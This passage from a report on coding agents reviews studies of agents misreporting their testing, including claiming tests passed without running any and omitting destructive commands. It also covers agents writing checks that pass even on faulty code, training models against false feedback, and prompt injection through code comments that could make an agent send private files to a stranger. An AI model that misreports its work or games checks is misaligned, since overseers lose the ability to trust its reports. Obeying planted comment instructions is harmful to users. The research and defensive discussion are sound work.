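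An agent may also misreport its testing. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of the commands they had run. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most of the 14 setups did none of them. The count combines all three problems, so it doesn't show how many runs included a false claim about tests.

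Even a test that runs and passes may not show whether the edit worked. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of an agent that edits code to fix a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent then tests only that the output is text, which was already true before the edit.

They measured how common this is by rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix when all its comparable passing checks also passed on the faulty code.

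The researchers then had the harness report to the agent whether each passing check also passed on the faulty code. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative checks, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder to consider what its checks proved. The extra tests took only about 11 seconds per run. However, the agent fixed almost the same share of bugs either way, 66.8% with the feedback and 66.0% with the reminder. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.6 Terra, the general reminder helped, but the specific feedback added no detectable benefit.

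This feedback also can't correct a false belief about what the code should do. For example, the earlier test expects pauses of 500 and 1,000 seconds because its author believed the comment on `retry_delay`. It fails on the original program, which doesn't retry at all, and passes on the wrong edit, so it would count as informative. Of the real checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the agent's version, 26.9% also failed on the developers' own fix. A benchmark can reveal this because the correct fix already exists, but an agent doing new work has no such fix to compare with.

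### Training on misleading material

Developers could also train models to cope with false context. The published methods are similar but don't directly test this. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) trained six models on prompts with altered characters, words or sentences. The loss of performance on altered prompts usually shrank by only about 4–6%, while Pass@1 on ordinary prompts fell by about 1–3%. Coping with a typo or an oddly worded sentence is a different skill from doubting a fluent comment that is wrong.

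*COBALT* (2026) trains models to improve a program over several turns, using test results after each attempt. The researchers altered some of the tests so that the results were wrong, and added between 6,000 and 7,000 such examples to the training data of each of two 8-billion-parameter models.

Without these examples, Pass@1 fell with every turn of false feedback. With them, it stayed above its first-attempt score for three turns, the longest sequence used in training. In the remaining failures, the model most often drifted away from the original task.

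This is the best evidence that training can reduce the harm from false context, but it concerns test results in short programming problems. A model can compare those results with the task description, but it has less to check a comment about units against. This kind of training could also teach a model to dismiss correct feedback, so an evaluation should include both correct and incorrect feedback.

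### Trust in files and security

Changing how much a model trusts a project's files also affects its protection against prompt injection. An agent that treated everything in the code as an instruction might send private files to a stranger if a comment contained an instruction to do so.

A code-first rule should therefore treat code only as evidence of how the project does things. If every file uses `logging`, the agent can use it too, but if a comment in one of those files contains an instruction to run a script, the rule gives the agent no reason to follow it. Xu and Wu's sentence covers only conventions, but a looser version, such as "existing code takes precedence over all documentation", would not have that limit. They tested neither wording on projects with planted instructions.

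Some written rules should never give way to existing code. If the instruction file forbids writing passwords to the log and an old function does it anyway, the agent should follow the rule and report the function. The same applies to rules about login checks and permissions. Telling the agent to favor existing code over written rules only for conventions still leaves some risk, because someone who can add code to a project can plant an unsafe pattern for agents to copy. It is safer to put this instruction in the instruction files of projects whose code the user already trusts than in the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project the user opens, including ones written by strangers.
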